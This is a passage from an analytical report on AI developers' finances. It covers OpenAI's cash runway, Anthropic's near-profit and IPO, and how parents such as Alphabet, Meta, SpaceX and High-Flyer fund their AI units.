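cash at the end of 2026 = 25 + 11 − 45 + money received from the $122 billion round

If the whole $122 billion arrives by then, OpenAI will have $113 billion left, enough for 2.8 years at the burn expected for 2027. Amazon and SoftBank had already paid $70 billion of it by the end of July, which is more than half. With only half, OpenAI would have $52 billion left, enough for 1.3 years.

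The table adds the other investors one at a time. The last column uses OpenAI's July forecast for the later years. After $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, $193 billion of the forecast total is left for 2028 to 2030, an average of $64 billion a year.

| Money received from the round | $ billion received | Cash at end of 2026, $ billion | Runway from January 2027 at $40 billion a year | Runway if burn rises to $64 billion from 2028 |
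| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the total | 61 | 52 | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| Amazon and two SoftBank payments | 70 | 61 | 1.5 years | 1.3 years |
| SoftBank's third payment as well | 80 | 71 | 1.8 years | 1.5 years |
| The $12 billion from other investors as well | 92 | 83 | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Nvidia's $30 billion as well | 122 | 113 | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |

OpenAI's cash would run out in the spring or summer of 2028 with only the payments that filings and company announcements confirm, or some time in 2029 with all of the money. Every row leaves out further fundraising and new loans. The rows also leave out any securities OpenAI held at the end of 2025, which would make the money last longer, and any cash it has spent on buying back shares or repaying debt, which would make it run out sooner.

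The forecast for 2027 assumes that revenue triples, from $35 billion to $105 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, OpenAI would earn $15 billion less gross profit than forecast, at its 2025 gross margin. Burn would then be $55 billion, and even $113 billion of cash would last only 2.1 years. This assumes OpenAI can avoid the cost of serving the customers it didn't win. If it had already committed to pay for all the compute, burn would be $75 billion and the $113 billion would last 1.5 years. At that rate, $61 billion would run out before the end of 2027.

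According to its July forecast, OpenAI needs $278 billion for the five years to 2030. Its opening cash, together with the full $122 billion and the first $11 billion of the new round, supplies $158 billion, which leaves it $120 billion short. An IPO about as large as Anthropic's, which raised more than $100 billion in November, would cover most of that. If burn stays near the forecast, OpenAI can pay its 2027 bills without raising the money in the first half of that year. But if it waits until 2028, it would be trying to raise the money with perhaps a few months of cash left.

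### Two earlier predictions

In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of funds by 2030, according to *OpenAI won't make money by 2030* (Lichtenberg, 2025). HSBC's analysts expected OpenAI to spend $792 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, including $620 billion on renting data centres. They forecast a shortfall even though they expected revenue to grow to more than $213 billion in 2030, helped by a larger share of paying users and a slice of the digital advertising market.

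A year later, HSBC's estimate of the funding gap looks about right. OpenAI's July forecast implies that it needed $253 billion of new money from the start of 2026, more than HSBC had estimated, though the two calculations use different start dates and assumptions. If all the promised money arrives, OpenAI will have raised $133 billion in 2026, almost two-thirds of HSBC's figure. HSBC had estimated only how much funding OpenAI would need, though some readers took its forecast as a sign that the company was about to fail.

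HSBC also listed ways to close the gap. Doubling the share of users who pay, from 10% to 20%, could add $194 billion of revenue. That increase has not begun, as OpenAI now has nearly 100 million subscribers among 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 8%. The bank thought borrowing might be the hardest route, because Oracle and Meta had already borrowed heavily for data centres and worried investors. OpenAI's trouble over its lack of a credit rating supports that view so far.

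In January 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, made the bolder prediction in the New York Times that OpenAI could run out of money within 18 months. According to Tom's Hardware's summary, he argued that investors would in theory fund the years between a great invention and its first profits, but that AI companies were spending cash too fast. Microsoft and Meta could afford to wait because they already had profitable businesses. Most ChatGPT users paid nothing and would switch to another service if the free one they used added advertisements or limits. Mallaby thought this problem was temporary because an assistant that knows a user's habits is harder to leave.

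Mallaby's estimate of 18 months was fair for a company that could raise nothing more. OpenAI had about $25 billion and at the time expected to burn $17 billion in 2026. The remaining $8 billion would have lasted less than six months at the same pace. Burn turned out to be so much higher that, without new money, the cash would have run out in the second half of 2026. But Mallaby did not expect investors to promise $110 billion, as they did the month after his article. That was nearly three times the $40 billion he had credited Altman with raising in what was then the largest private round in history. The payments already confirmed should fund OpenAI well past mid-2027, when he expected its money to run out.

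### Why investors still buy

OpenAI responded to the December reports by saying that its annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter and that its number of business customers had doubled. Deutscher reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted that the first half of the year was slow and said the recovery began with the launch of a new model in June.

OpenAI's recent growth makes the 2027 forecast more plausible than it looks. Its run rate rose from about $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion at the end of September 2026, multiplying by two and a half in nine months. To bring in $105 billion over 2027, it would have to roughly double that run rate by the middle of that year, another nine months later. However, most of the 2026 increase came in a single quarter, and percentage growth usually slows as a company gets larger.

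OpenAI's operating loss has also shrunk relative to revenue, from $2.37 per dollar of revenue in 2024 to $1.60 in 2025 and about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. An investor who believes that trend will continue can accept a larger loss in dollars. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that investor pays about 36 times the revenue expected for 2026, but only 12 times the revenue OpenAI forecasts for 2027.

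When SoftBank committed its latest $30 billion, its founder, Masayoshi Son, called OpenAI "a clear leader" with an unequalled number of users. He said the investment would advance SoftBank's own plans for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The commitment brings SoftBank's total to $64.6 billion for about 13% of OpenAI. SoftBank is also expected to join the new round, as is the venture capital firm Sequoia, according to Kitson. SoftBank has another reason to want the round to succeed, since it values its shares every quarter and its borrowing limit depends on what its holdings are worth.

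Amazon and Nvidia sell cloud services and chips, so they can gain from OpenAI's spending even if its shares disappoint. Siegler sees the technology companies' stakes as insurance in case their own AI models fall behind. That makes them more patient than investors who need a good price for the shares, but it also makes their purchases weak evidence of what the shares are worth.

Investors without such ties are more doubtful. One who owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the two companies' valuations should not be within 20% of each other. The head of a venture capital firm complained to The Economist that in funding talks "you are not even allowed to ask" how much cash OpenAI burns. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked Altman on a podcast how OpenAI would pay for its spending commitments, Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

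Two investors think OpenAI may have to go public below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves, Dina reports. That would hurt those who bought in November, but OpenAI would have to sell only a slightly larger stake to raise the same amount. To raise $100 billion, it would have to sell 7.4% of the company at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 9.1% at $1 trillion. Even at $625 billion, it could raise that sum by selling about 14%, if enough investors wanted the shares. This would cover more than two years of cash burn at the rate it expects in 2027.

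## How did Anthropic come close to profit?

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the quarter to June 2026, then a small loss in the following quarter. By Mowshowitz's count from the prospectus, it had raised about $141 billion by mid-2026 and still had about $131 billion of it. OpenAI, by contrast, had nearly used up the money from its earlier funding rounds by the end of 2025.

Anthropic published its accounts in a prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended the prospectus on 2 November to add third-quarter results. Auditors have not checked the 2026 figures.

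### Revenue and operating results

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It made an operating loss in all three years. Its net loss in 2025 was $42 billion, but $34 billion of that was an accounting charge, as Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The operating loss and all other items made up the remaining $8 billion or so.

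The table shows 2026 so far. The revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters come from the amendment, as reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second quarter.

| $ billion | January–March | April–June | July–September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
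| Growth on the previous quarter | 132% | 144% | 47% |
| Operating costs | 6.40 | 10.58 | 17.52 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |
| Share pay and donations, approximate | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Adjusted result, approximate | −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 |

Over the nine months, Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue, or less than 4 cents per dollar of revenue. OpenAI lost about $1.35 per dollar in the third quarter. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan, and Anthropic counts the full value of those sales, which makes its loss per dollar look a little smaller. But this accounting doesn't change the loss in dollars, which is also far smaller than OpenAI's.

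### Adjusted profit and net loss

Anthropic's adjusted result excludes pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions. These items came to about $3.1 billion in the third quarter, judging by the adjusted margins in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Of this, $2 billion was for a programme that matches employees' donations. The remaining $1.1 billion or so was pay in shares, about $200,000 for each of the company's 5,300 employees that quarter.

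Anthropic's operating loss for the first half was $693 million, but its net loss was $80.7 billion because its convertible notes rose in value along with its shares. The company's valuation rose about fivefold, from $183 billion in late 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026.

The increase in the notes' value accounts for $72.4 billion of the half-year loss. Another $7.6 billion came from items below the operating result, such as interest, tax and other financing contracts. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that the net loss for the year had reached $104 billion by the end of September, including $94 billion of accounting adjustments. Mowshowitz points out that the notes had in effect already become shares.

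### Why revenue overtook costs

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which PitchBook put at 80% of its sales in June 2026. Most of its revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so their bills rise with use. By September, about 250 of them had each spent at least $10 million in the previous year. Customers that Anthropic already had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

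The Decoder attributes the growth mainly to coding tools and to models that carry out long tasks on their own. An assistant that works through a large program for an hour uses far more tokens than one that answers a question. Anthropic also changed how Opus 4.7 divides text into tokens, which made the model more expensive for users.

Compute costs grew much more slowly than sales. They took 71 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first quarter, and Anthropic expected them to take 56 cents in the second, according to Quartz (2026). Lorica calculates from the accounts that the final figure was about 48 cents. These figures include training. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the gross margin is above 80%, which would put the cost of serving alone below 20 cents per dollar. That margin excludes the share of sales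 that Anthropic pays to Amazon and other partners. It is still far higher than OpenAI's 43% in 2025, and it explains how revenue from existing models could pay for research on new ones.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic told investors not to expect a full year of profit before 2028. But in May 2026 it forecast a second-quarter operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion, and it exceeded both forecasts.

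### The third-quarter loss

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, and costs rose by $6.9 billion. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the donation charge and on $5 billion of compute rented under short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. If the short-term compute had been 11% cheaper, the company would have broken even. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of $1.4 billion.

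Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, slightly more than its operating loss. Anthropic would not necessarily have earned all of that money at the old prices, because customers might have bought less. But the cuts show that competition was already reducing the margin Anthropic needed to make a profit.

Slower growth is harder to explain. Mowshowitz suggests that some customers disliked Anthropic's recent models, that its Fable model raised concerns about data retention, and that OpenAI had a strong new release. He expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises the more worrying possibility that demand for Anthropic's coding tool and other products is nearing saturation. One quarter of data isn't enough to tell whether it is, and growth of 47% in three months, if sustained,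 would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

### Did a discount create the profit?

Zitron's *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle* (2026) disputed the second-quarter profit before the quarter ended, pointing to Anthropic's contract for compute from SpaceX. Willison (2026) quotes the terms from SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with "a reduced fee" in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into use. Zitron argued that the discount had produced the profit, and that at full price Anthropic's costs would keep rising in line with its revenue.

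The full fee for May and June would have been $2.5 billion. SpaceX did not disclose the reduction, but anything above 39% would have exceeded Anthropic's $974 million profit. If SpaceX charged nothing, paying the full fee would have turned that profit into a loss of $1.5 billion. Zitron's explanation is therefore possible. However, Anthropic also received less capacity in those months, so the lower fee was not necessarily a discount. The published terms don't show whether the price per machine was lower.

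The third quarter is a better test, because Anthropic then owed the full fee, $3.75 billion for the three months. It made an operating loss, as Zitron had predicted, and blamed $5 billion of short-term compute. The SpaceX fee may well make up most of that sum, since either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. If so, Zitron was also right that paying SpaceX's full price would hurt Anthropic's results.

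His claim that costs simply follow revenue has held up less well. Excluding share-based pay and donations, Anthropic spent about $1.13 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter, $0.81 in the second and $0.85 in the third. Paying SpaceX in full reversed some of the improvement, but most of it remained.

Zitron also doubted Anthropic's reported revenue. In March 2026 Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had told a court under oath that the company's revenue exceeded $5 billion "to date". Zitron could not reconcile this with reports of $4.5 billion in 2025 and $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The revenue figures in the prospectus for 2023 to 2025 add up to $5.03 billion, so Rao's number fits if he counted only up to December 2025.

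After the prospectus appeared, Zitron argued instead in *Exit Liquidity* (2026) that Anthropic would never look better. He accused it of misleading investors by showing them a good second quarter just before its spending commitments changed the business. The October filing did leave out the third quarter, but Anthropic published its loss for that quarter a week later, more than two weeks before it priced its shares. Mowshowitz thought 26 days had been too short to prepare full third-quarter accounts for the October filing.

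The point about future spending is stronger, and less hostile observers share it. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told clients that Anthropic had used its capital efficiently but that the coming quarters would test this, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term compute with its own dedicated infrastructure. That should lower the cost per unit of compute, but Anthropic will have to pay for the capacity even if customers don't need it.

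### The risk of buying too much compute

Amodei described this danger on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A developer whose revenue has been growing tenfold a year could order compute assuming that the growth will continue. If the expected growth comes a year late, the developer goes bankrupt, because it still owes the full bill for compute and lacks the revenue to pay it. In his example, even $800 billion of revenue could not save a company that had bought $1 trillion of compute.

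Suppose a developer has $10 billion in revenue and expects it to triple each year, to $30 billion next year and $90 billion the year after. It must decide now how much compute to order for that later year. Serving $90 billion of sales would take $60 billion of compute, and serving $30 billion would take $20 billion. The developer's other costs that year will be $10 billion, and it will start the year with $30 billion in cash.

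| Compute ordered, $ billion | Revenue if growth is on time | Result | Revenue if growth is a year late | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 90 | +20 | 30 | −40 |
| 20 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

If the company places the large order and demand arrives a year late, it runs out of cash in nine months, even though its sales have tripled since the order. The small order is safe, but if demand arrives on time, the company has to turn away $60 billion of sales, which its rivals can take.

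If the developer had $50 billion in the bank instead of $30 billion, it would survive the year of delay, reach $90 billion of revenue the following year and make its $20 billion profit. This gives a company in Anthropic's position a reason to raise far more money than it is losing.

Anthropic had instead ordered too little computing capacity, so in 2026 it paid high short-term prices to serve customers it hadn't planned for. Amodei had told Fortune in late 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center" (Fortune, 2026). Since then Anthropic has signed commitments of about $895 billion, and it now runs much more of the risk he described.

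### Cash, the IPO and runway

By mid-2026, Anthropic had used only about $10 billion of the money it had raised, partly because two-thirds of that money came from two recent rounds. It raised $30 billion in February (Zitron, 2026) and $65 billion in May (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Williams found that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash at the end of June.

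Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Interest income, depreciation, customer prepayments and unpaid bills, among other items, could explain why this exceeds the adjusted profit of $1.6 billion, though some of these raise cash flow only once. If cash flow continued at that rate, Anthropic could fund its operations indefinitely without new investment, not counting equipment purchases.

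Anthropic raised roughly $79 billion more, before fees, from its IPO in November. *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. Anthropic sold about 956 million of them, and existing shareholders sold the rest. The banks running such a sale can usually buy up to 15% more shares, which would bring the total to about $93 billion, so figures above $100 billion don't fit these terms.

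The $1.5 trillion valuation was at the bottom of the $1.5–2 trillion range that press reports had led investors to expect, but demand was stronger than Anthropic had first assumed. It first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, then raised both the number and the price. The shares also rose on their first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company with these results can evidently still sell many shares, even though Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "our losses will continue" and that it might not grow "at all".

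At the end of September Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an unused credit line. With the IPO money it has about $226 billion. That seems likely to last through the next year, when $70 billion of its compute commitments fall due. Even if revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year at the third quarter's pace. Ortutay is more pessimistic, writing that it will probably run through its cash quickly if it can't raise more soon.

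Later years look harder because about $378 billion of commitments fall due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, an average of $116 billion a year. Compute makes up more than half of Anthropic's costs, so its other cash costs are at most about $23 billion a year at the third quarter's rate. With no growth, Anthropic would burn about $25 billion in the first year and $71 billion a year after that, and its money would last until the middle of 2030. If revenue fell by half and Anthropic could not cancel any compute, the money would run out in the spring of 2029.

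Both estimates count the credit line as available funds and assume that Anthropic buys no compute beyond what it has already ordered, though Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute. To pay its commitments and other costs from sales alone, Anthropic would need revenue of about $139 billion a year from late 2027, twice its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of that year.

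## How long do parent companies keep paying?

Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising and has spent some of it on DeepMind's research for nearly 13 years. Google DeepMind has therefore never had to raise venture capital for its models.

A parent can pay for a loss-making unit by buying new shares in it, lending it money and later cancelling the debt, or buying its services. The choice affects the profit or loss the unit reports, so a unit that reports a profit may still depend entirely on its parent. Suppose a laboratory costs £100 million a year to run and has no outside customers. If its parent pays £37 million for its research and lends it the rest, the laboratory reports a loss of £63 million. If the parent pays £106 million for the research, the laboratory reports a profit of £6 million. The group spends £100 million either way, because payments between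 its own companies cancel out in its combined accounts.

### DeepMind's losses

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory founded in 2010, for £400 million in 2014. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company and must publish accounts, so outsiders can follow its results each year. City AM's *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent* gives its losses for 2015 and 2016. Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* gives those for 2017 and 2018, and Bloomberg's *Google’s DeepMind AI Research Costs Stretch Into the Billions* (2020) gives the loss for 2019. The 2018 cost figure is an estimate based on that year's revenue and loss.

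| £ million | Revenue | Costs | Revenue as a share of costs | Profit or loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 0 | 54 | 0% | −34 |
| 2016 | 40 | 164 | 25% | −94 |
| 2017 | 54 | 334 | 16% | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | about 570 | 18% | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | 37% | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | 780 | 106% | +44 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 109% | +102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 107% | +61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 110% | +113 |
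| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 119% | +174 |

Press reports sometimes give different loss figures for the same years. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* lists losses of £126.6 million for 2016 and £281.9 million for 2017, but those are before tax.

These sums were small for Alphabet. It earned $19 billion in 2016, according to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, so DeepMind's loss was less than 1% of its profit. By 2019 the loss had grown fivefold, to about $650 million, but that was still below 2% of the $34 billion Alphabet earned that year. Alphabet could have covered losses at that level for as long as it wanted.

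DeepMind borrowed to cover the gap between its revenue and its costs. At the end of 2018 it had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including £883 million owed to its owner, and its revenue that year was £103 million. An independent company in that position would have needed a rescue, but Google's Irish unit waived the repayment and interest on a £1.1 billion loan, turning a debt DeepMind could not repay into shareholder funding. DeepMind's later accounts list a "capital contribution" of £1,114.8 million, which is almost certainly the same money.

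Alphabet probably put in another £500 million. DeepMind's losses from 2015 to 2019 add up to £1.38 billion, but the deficit in its accounts at the end of 2019 was about £880 million. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* shows that DeepMind issued shares on 24 October 2019 and filed a solvency statement four days later. British companies file such statements when they cancel share capital, which they can do to offset past losses. Alphabet may therefore have bought new shares, which DeepMind then cancelled to offset part of its deficit.

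### Profits from internal fees

DeepMind reported its first profit, £43.8 million, in 2020. Its revenue rose by £561 million from the year before, while its costs rose by £63 million. The filing attributes the revenue to research and development services for another company in the group, according to TechTalks' *DeepMind becomes profitable—and more enmeshed in Google’s business* (2021). Revenue rose because Alphabet had begun to pay all of DeepMind's costs through fees, not because DeepMind had found outside customers. Alphabet had previously paid about a third of the costs that way and covered the rest with loans.

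Alphabet's internal payments to DeepMind don't measure what anyone outside Alphabet would pay for the research. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, explains that the company sets its fee by adding a margin to its own expenses. As long as the margin stays the same, DeepMind makes a larger profit by spending more. In 2022 it cut its costs by £244 million, and its profit fell from £102 million to £61 million. Tax authorities do expect companies in the same group to charge each other roughly what strangers would pay, and DeepMind's auditors review its pricing policy, so the source who told CNBC that the payments could be "entirely arbitrary", as quoted by Hellard in *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, slightly overstated the case.

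DeepMind's margin rose from 7% of costs in 2022 to 19% in 2024. Its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 states that revenue is based on financial results "as agreed between parties". DeepMind also paid its parent a dividend of £175 million in 2023, more than its whole profit for that year.

DeepMind's accounts are good evidence that Alphabet was patient in the 2010s, but they are a poor guide to what Google's AI costs now. Other Alphabet companies employ DeepMind's staff and bill it for them, and DeepMind's British company had costs of only about $1.4 billion in 2024. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research that year. Google was training models to compete with OpenAI's, so other parts of Alphabet must have borne most of the expense. Alphabet does not publish a separate profit or loss for the models.

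DeepMind is profitable but still relies on a formal promise of support. Its 2024 accounts cite written assurances from Google LLC, Alphabet's main operating company, that it will provide "adequate financial support" for at least twelve months. The 2022 accounts contain the same assurance, and Bloomberg reported a similar one in 2020. Alphabet has therefore committed itself for only a year at a time, but it has repeatedly renewed the promise.

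### DeepMind's attempt to leave

According to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, summarised in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman persuaded the investor Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent of its parent company, Google. Their lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. Ten people familiar with Hassabis's career told Reuters (2025) that he and his co-founders had tried to isolate the laboratory from corporate interference. Google replied that DeepMind had looked for the best structure for its goals.

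Google called off the talks about DeepMind's autonomy in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted an independent DeepMind about 18 months at its 2019 rate of loss, or about a year without the fees from Alphabet.

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to keep from falling behind. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, became responsible for Gemini, the family of models Google puts into its products.

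Hassabis told Axios at Davos in early 2026 that he felt no "immediate pressure" to rush decisions about making money from sources such as advertisements. But in August he stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the unit and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that the latest Gemini model was months late and that several top researchers had left for rivals. Hassabis said he wanted time for the larger questions about AI, so his move is not clear evidence that Google forced a change. Still, as DeepMind's work became more important to Google's main business, Google rejected independence for the unit and gave it responsibility for products.

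### Meta and its founder's patience

Meta has paid for AI research since December 2013, when it hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to start a laboratory. In 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It then gathered its AI work into a new unit led by Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta does not publish a profit or loss for its AI work, which also improves the advertising it sells.

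Meta's annual results include separate figures for Reality Labs, its division for virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. These figures show how long Meta has been willing to fund a business with few sales.

| $ billion | Reality Labs' operating loss |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 10.2 |
| 2022 | 13.7 |
| 2023 | 16.1 |
| 2024 | 17.7 |
| 2025 | 19.2 |

Reality Labs lost about $84 billion over the six years. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls about 61% of shareholder votes, so other investors can sell their shares but can't remove him. Many sold in October 2022, when Meta's shares fell by about a quarter in a single day after poor results and a forecast of higher spending. The next month Meta laid off 11,000 people. Yet Reality Labs' losses grew every year from 2023 through 2025.

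Meta could afford Reality Labs' growing losses because profit from its apps grew faster. The loss was $5.5 billion larger in 2025 than in 2022, but it consumed 19% of the apps' operating profit, down from 32%.

Reality Labs' losses began to level off only when Zuckerberg's priorities changed. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's staff, and Zuckerberg told investors that its 2026 loss would be similar to 2025's and would probably be the peak. Meta was raising its spending on AI at the same time. A founder with a majority of votes can protect a unit from impatient shareholders for years, but only while the founder remains interested in it.

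### xAI inside SpaceX

Elon Musk started xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. His rocket company SpaceX bought it with shares in February 2026 and made it part of a division called SpaceXAI in May, according to TensorFeed. SpaceX went public in June. It also owns Starlink, a profitable satellite internet business.

Starlink's profit is too small to pay for SpaceX's frontier AI. Its operating income for 2025 was $4.4 billion, an average of $1.1 billion a quarter, according to *Anthropic is paying SpaceX $1.25B/month and other things hidden in the S-1*, a summary of SpaceX's prospectus. The AI segment made an operating loss of $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. SpaceX also spent $7.7 billion on AI infrastructure that quarter, more than three-quarters of its total investment, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*.

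SpaceX's AI unit therefore needs much more money, relative to its parent's earnings, than DeepMind or Reality Labs did. The table compares DeepMind's loss with Alphabet's net profit, Reality Labs' loss with the operating profit of Meta's apps, and the SpaceX unit's loss with Starlink's average quarterly operating income.

| Unit | Period | Loss, $ billion | Parent's profit, $ billion | Loss as a share of profit |
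| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind | 2019 | 0.65 | 34 | 2% |
| Reality Labs | 2022 | 13.7 | 42.7 | 32% |
| Reality Labs | 2025 | 19.2 | 102.5 | 19% |
| SpaceX's AI segment | First quarter of 2026 | 2.5 | 1.1 | about 220% |

A parent whose other profits cover less than half of a unit's loss must find the rest elsewhere. SpaceX had taken out a $20 billion bridge loan, and its June IPO let it raise money from stock market investors. In effect, xAI now gets a share of the money SpaceX raises instead of raising its own.

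SpaceX also rents its Colossus data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* puts the total at nearly $45 billion over the full term. If the other income and costs of SpaceX's AI segment had stayed at their first-quarter levels, a quarter's fees would have turned its operating loss into an operating profit of about $1.3 billion.

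The segment would still have used far more cash than it brought in. Anthropic's fee would take more than six months to cover what SpaceX invested in AI infrastructure in that quarter alone. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure* cites a PitchBook estimate that the fee would repay SpaceX's investment in under a month. That estimate uses a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt from an earlier draft of the prospectus, which can hardly include the chips. According to TensorFeed, the first Colossus data centre has more than 220,000 chips and draws about 300 megawatts. At $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $5.5 billion, or about $18 million per megawatt.

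According to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*, SpaceX rushed to build these data centres for xAI and now rents them to Anthropic, which makes a rival model. The two sites together had more than a gigawatt of computing power. Dylan Patel says SpaceX charges $25–40 million per megawatt. At that price, Anthropic's $15 billion a year would pay for 375 to 600 megawatts, so SpaceX may have rented out around half of the computing power it built for its own models.

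A parent determined to put Grok ahead of its rivals would be unlikely to rent computing power to Anthropic unless Grok had too few users, or its researchers too few experiments, to fill the data centres. SpaceX also had a reason to want new revenue quickly, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. It signed the agreements in May, published its prospectus on 20 May and sold the shares a few weeks later. Either explanation suggests that, for now, SpaceX values the income from its data centres more than extra compute for Grok. The contract has a 90-day notice period, which Devtake calls short for a contract of this size, so SpaceX could take the computing power back within months, and Anthropic could leave just as quickly.

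### DeepSeek and a hedge fund

Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 with money from its parent, High-Flyer, a hedge fund he had co-founded that trades shares using machine learning. High-Flyer had bought thousands of AI chips for its own work before the United States restricted their sale to China. In 2024, Liang told a Chinese interviewer that DeepSeek had no plans to raise outside money in the near term and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not funding.

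DeepSeek could rely on such a parent because it spent little by American standards. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, it estimated that the final training run cost $5.6 million. DeepSeek based that figure on an assumed rental price for the chips and left out staff, earlier experiments and failed attempts, so the full cost of developing the model was much higher.

A hedge fund's income also varies much more than an advertising company's. Managers usually charge a small yearly fee on the money they invest and take a share of any gains. Press estimates in early 2025 put High-Flyer's funds at about $8 billion. If a manager of that size charged 1% a year and a fifth of the gains, it would collect $400 million in a year when its investments rose by 20%, and $80 million in a year when they did not rise. Such a parent can support a frugal laboratory, but it couldn't fund spending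 on OpenAI's scale even in a good year, because $400 million would have paid for only about a week of OpenAI's research in 2025.

### What the largest companies can afford

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have far more money than SpaceX or High-Flyer, but their spending now strains even them. Their capital spending, which pays for long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, came to about $410 billion in 2025. Fortune reported in October 2026 that their plans could bring it to $740 billion that year.

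Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for such assets. The table compares the companies' 2026 plans with their 2025 operating cash flow, as reported in their own results.

| $ billion | Operating cash flow, 2025 | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Spending as a share of cash flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 140 | about 220 | 158% |
| Alphabet | 165 | up to 205 | 124% |
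| Microsoft | 161 | about 170 | 106% |
| Meta | 116 | up to 145 | 125% |
| Total | 581 | up to 740 | 127% |

The last column overstates the strain, because cash flow has probably grown since 2025 and some of the spending isn't related to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Microsoft's figure also includes leases that it pays for over many years. But The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow.

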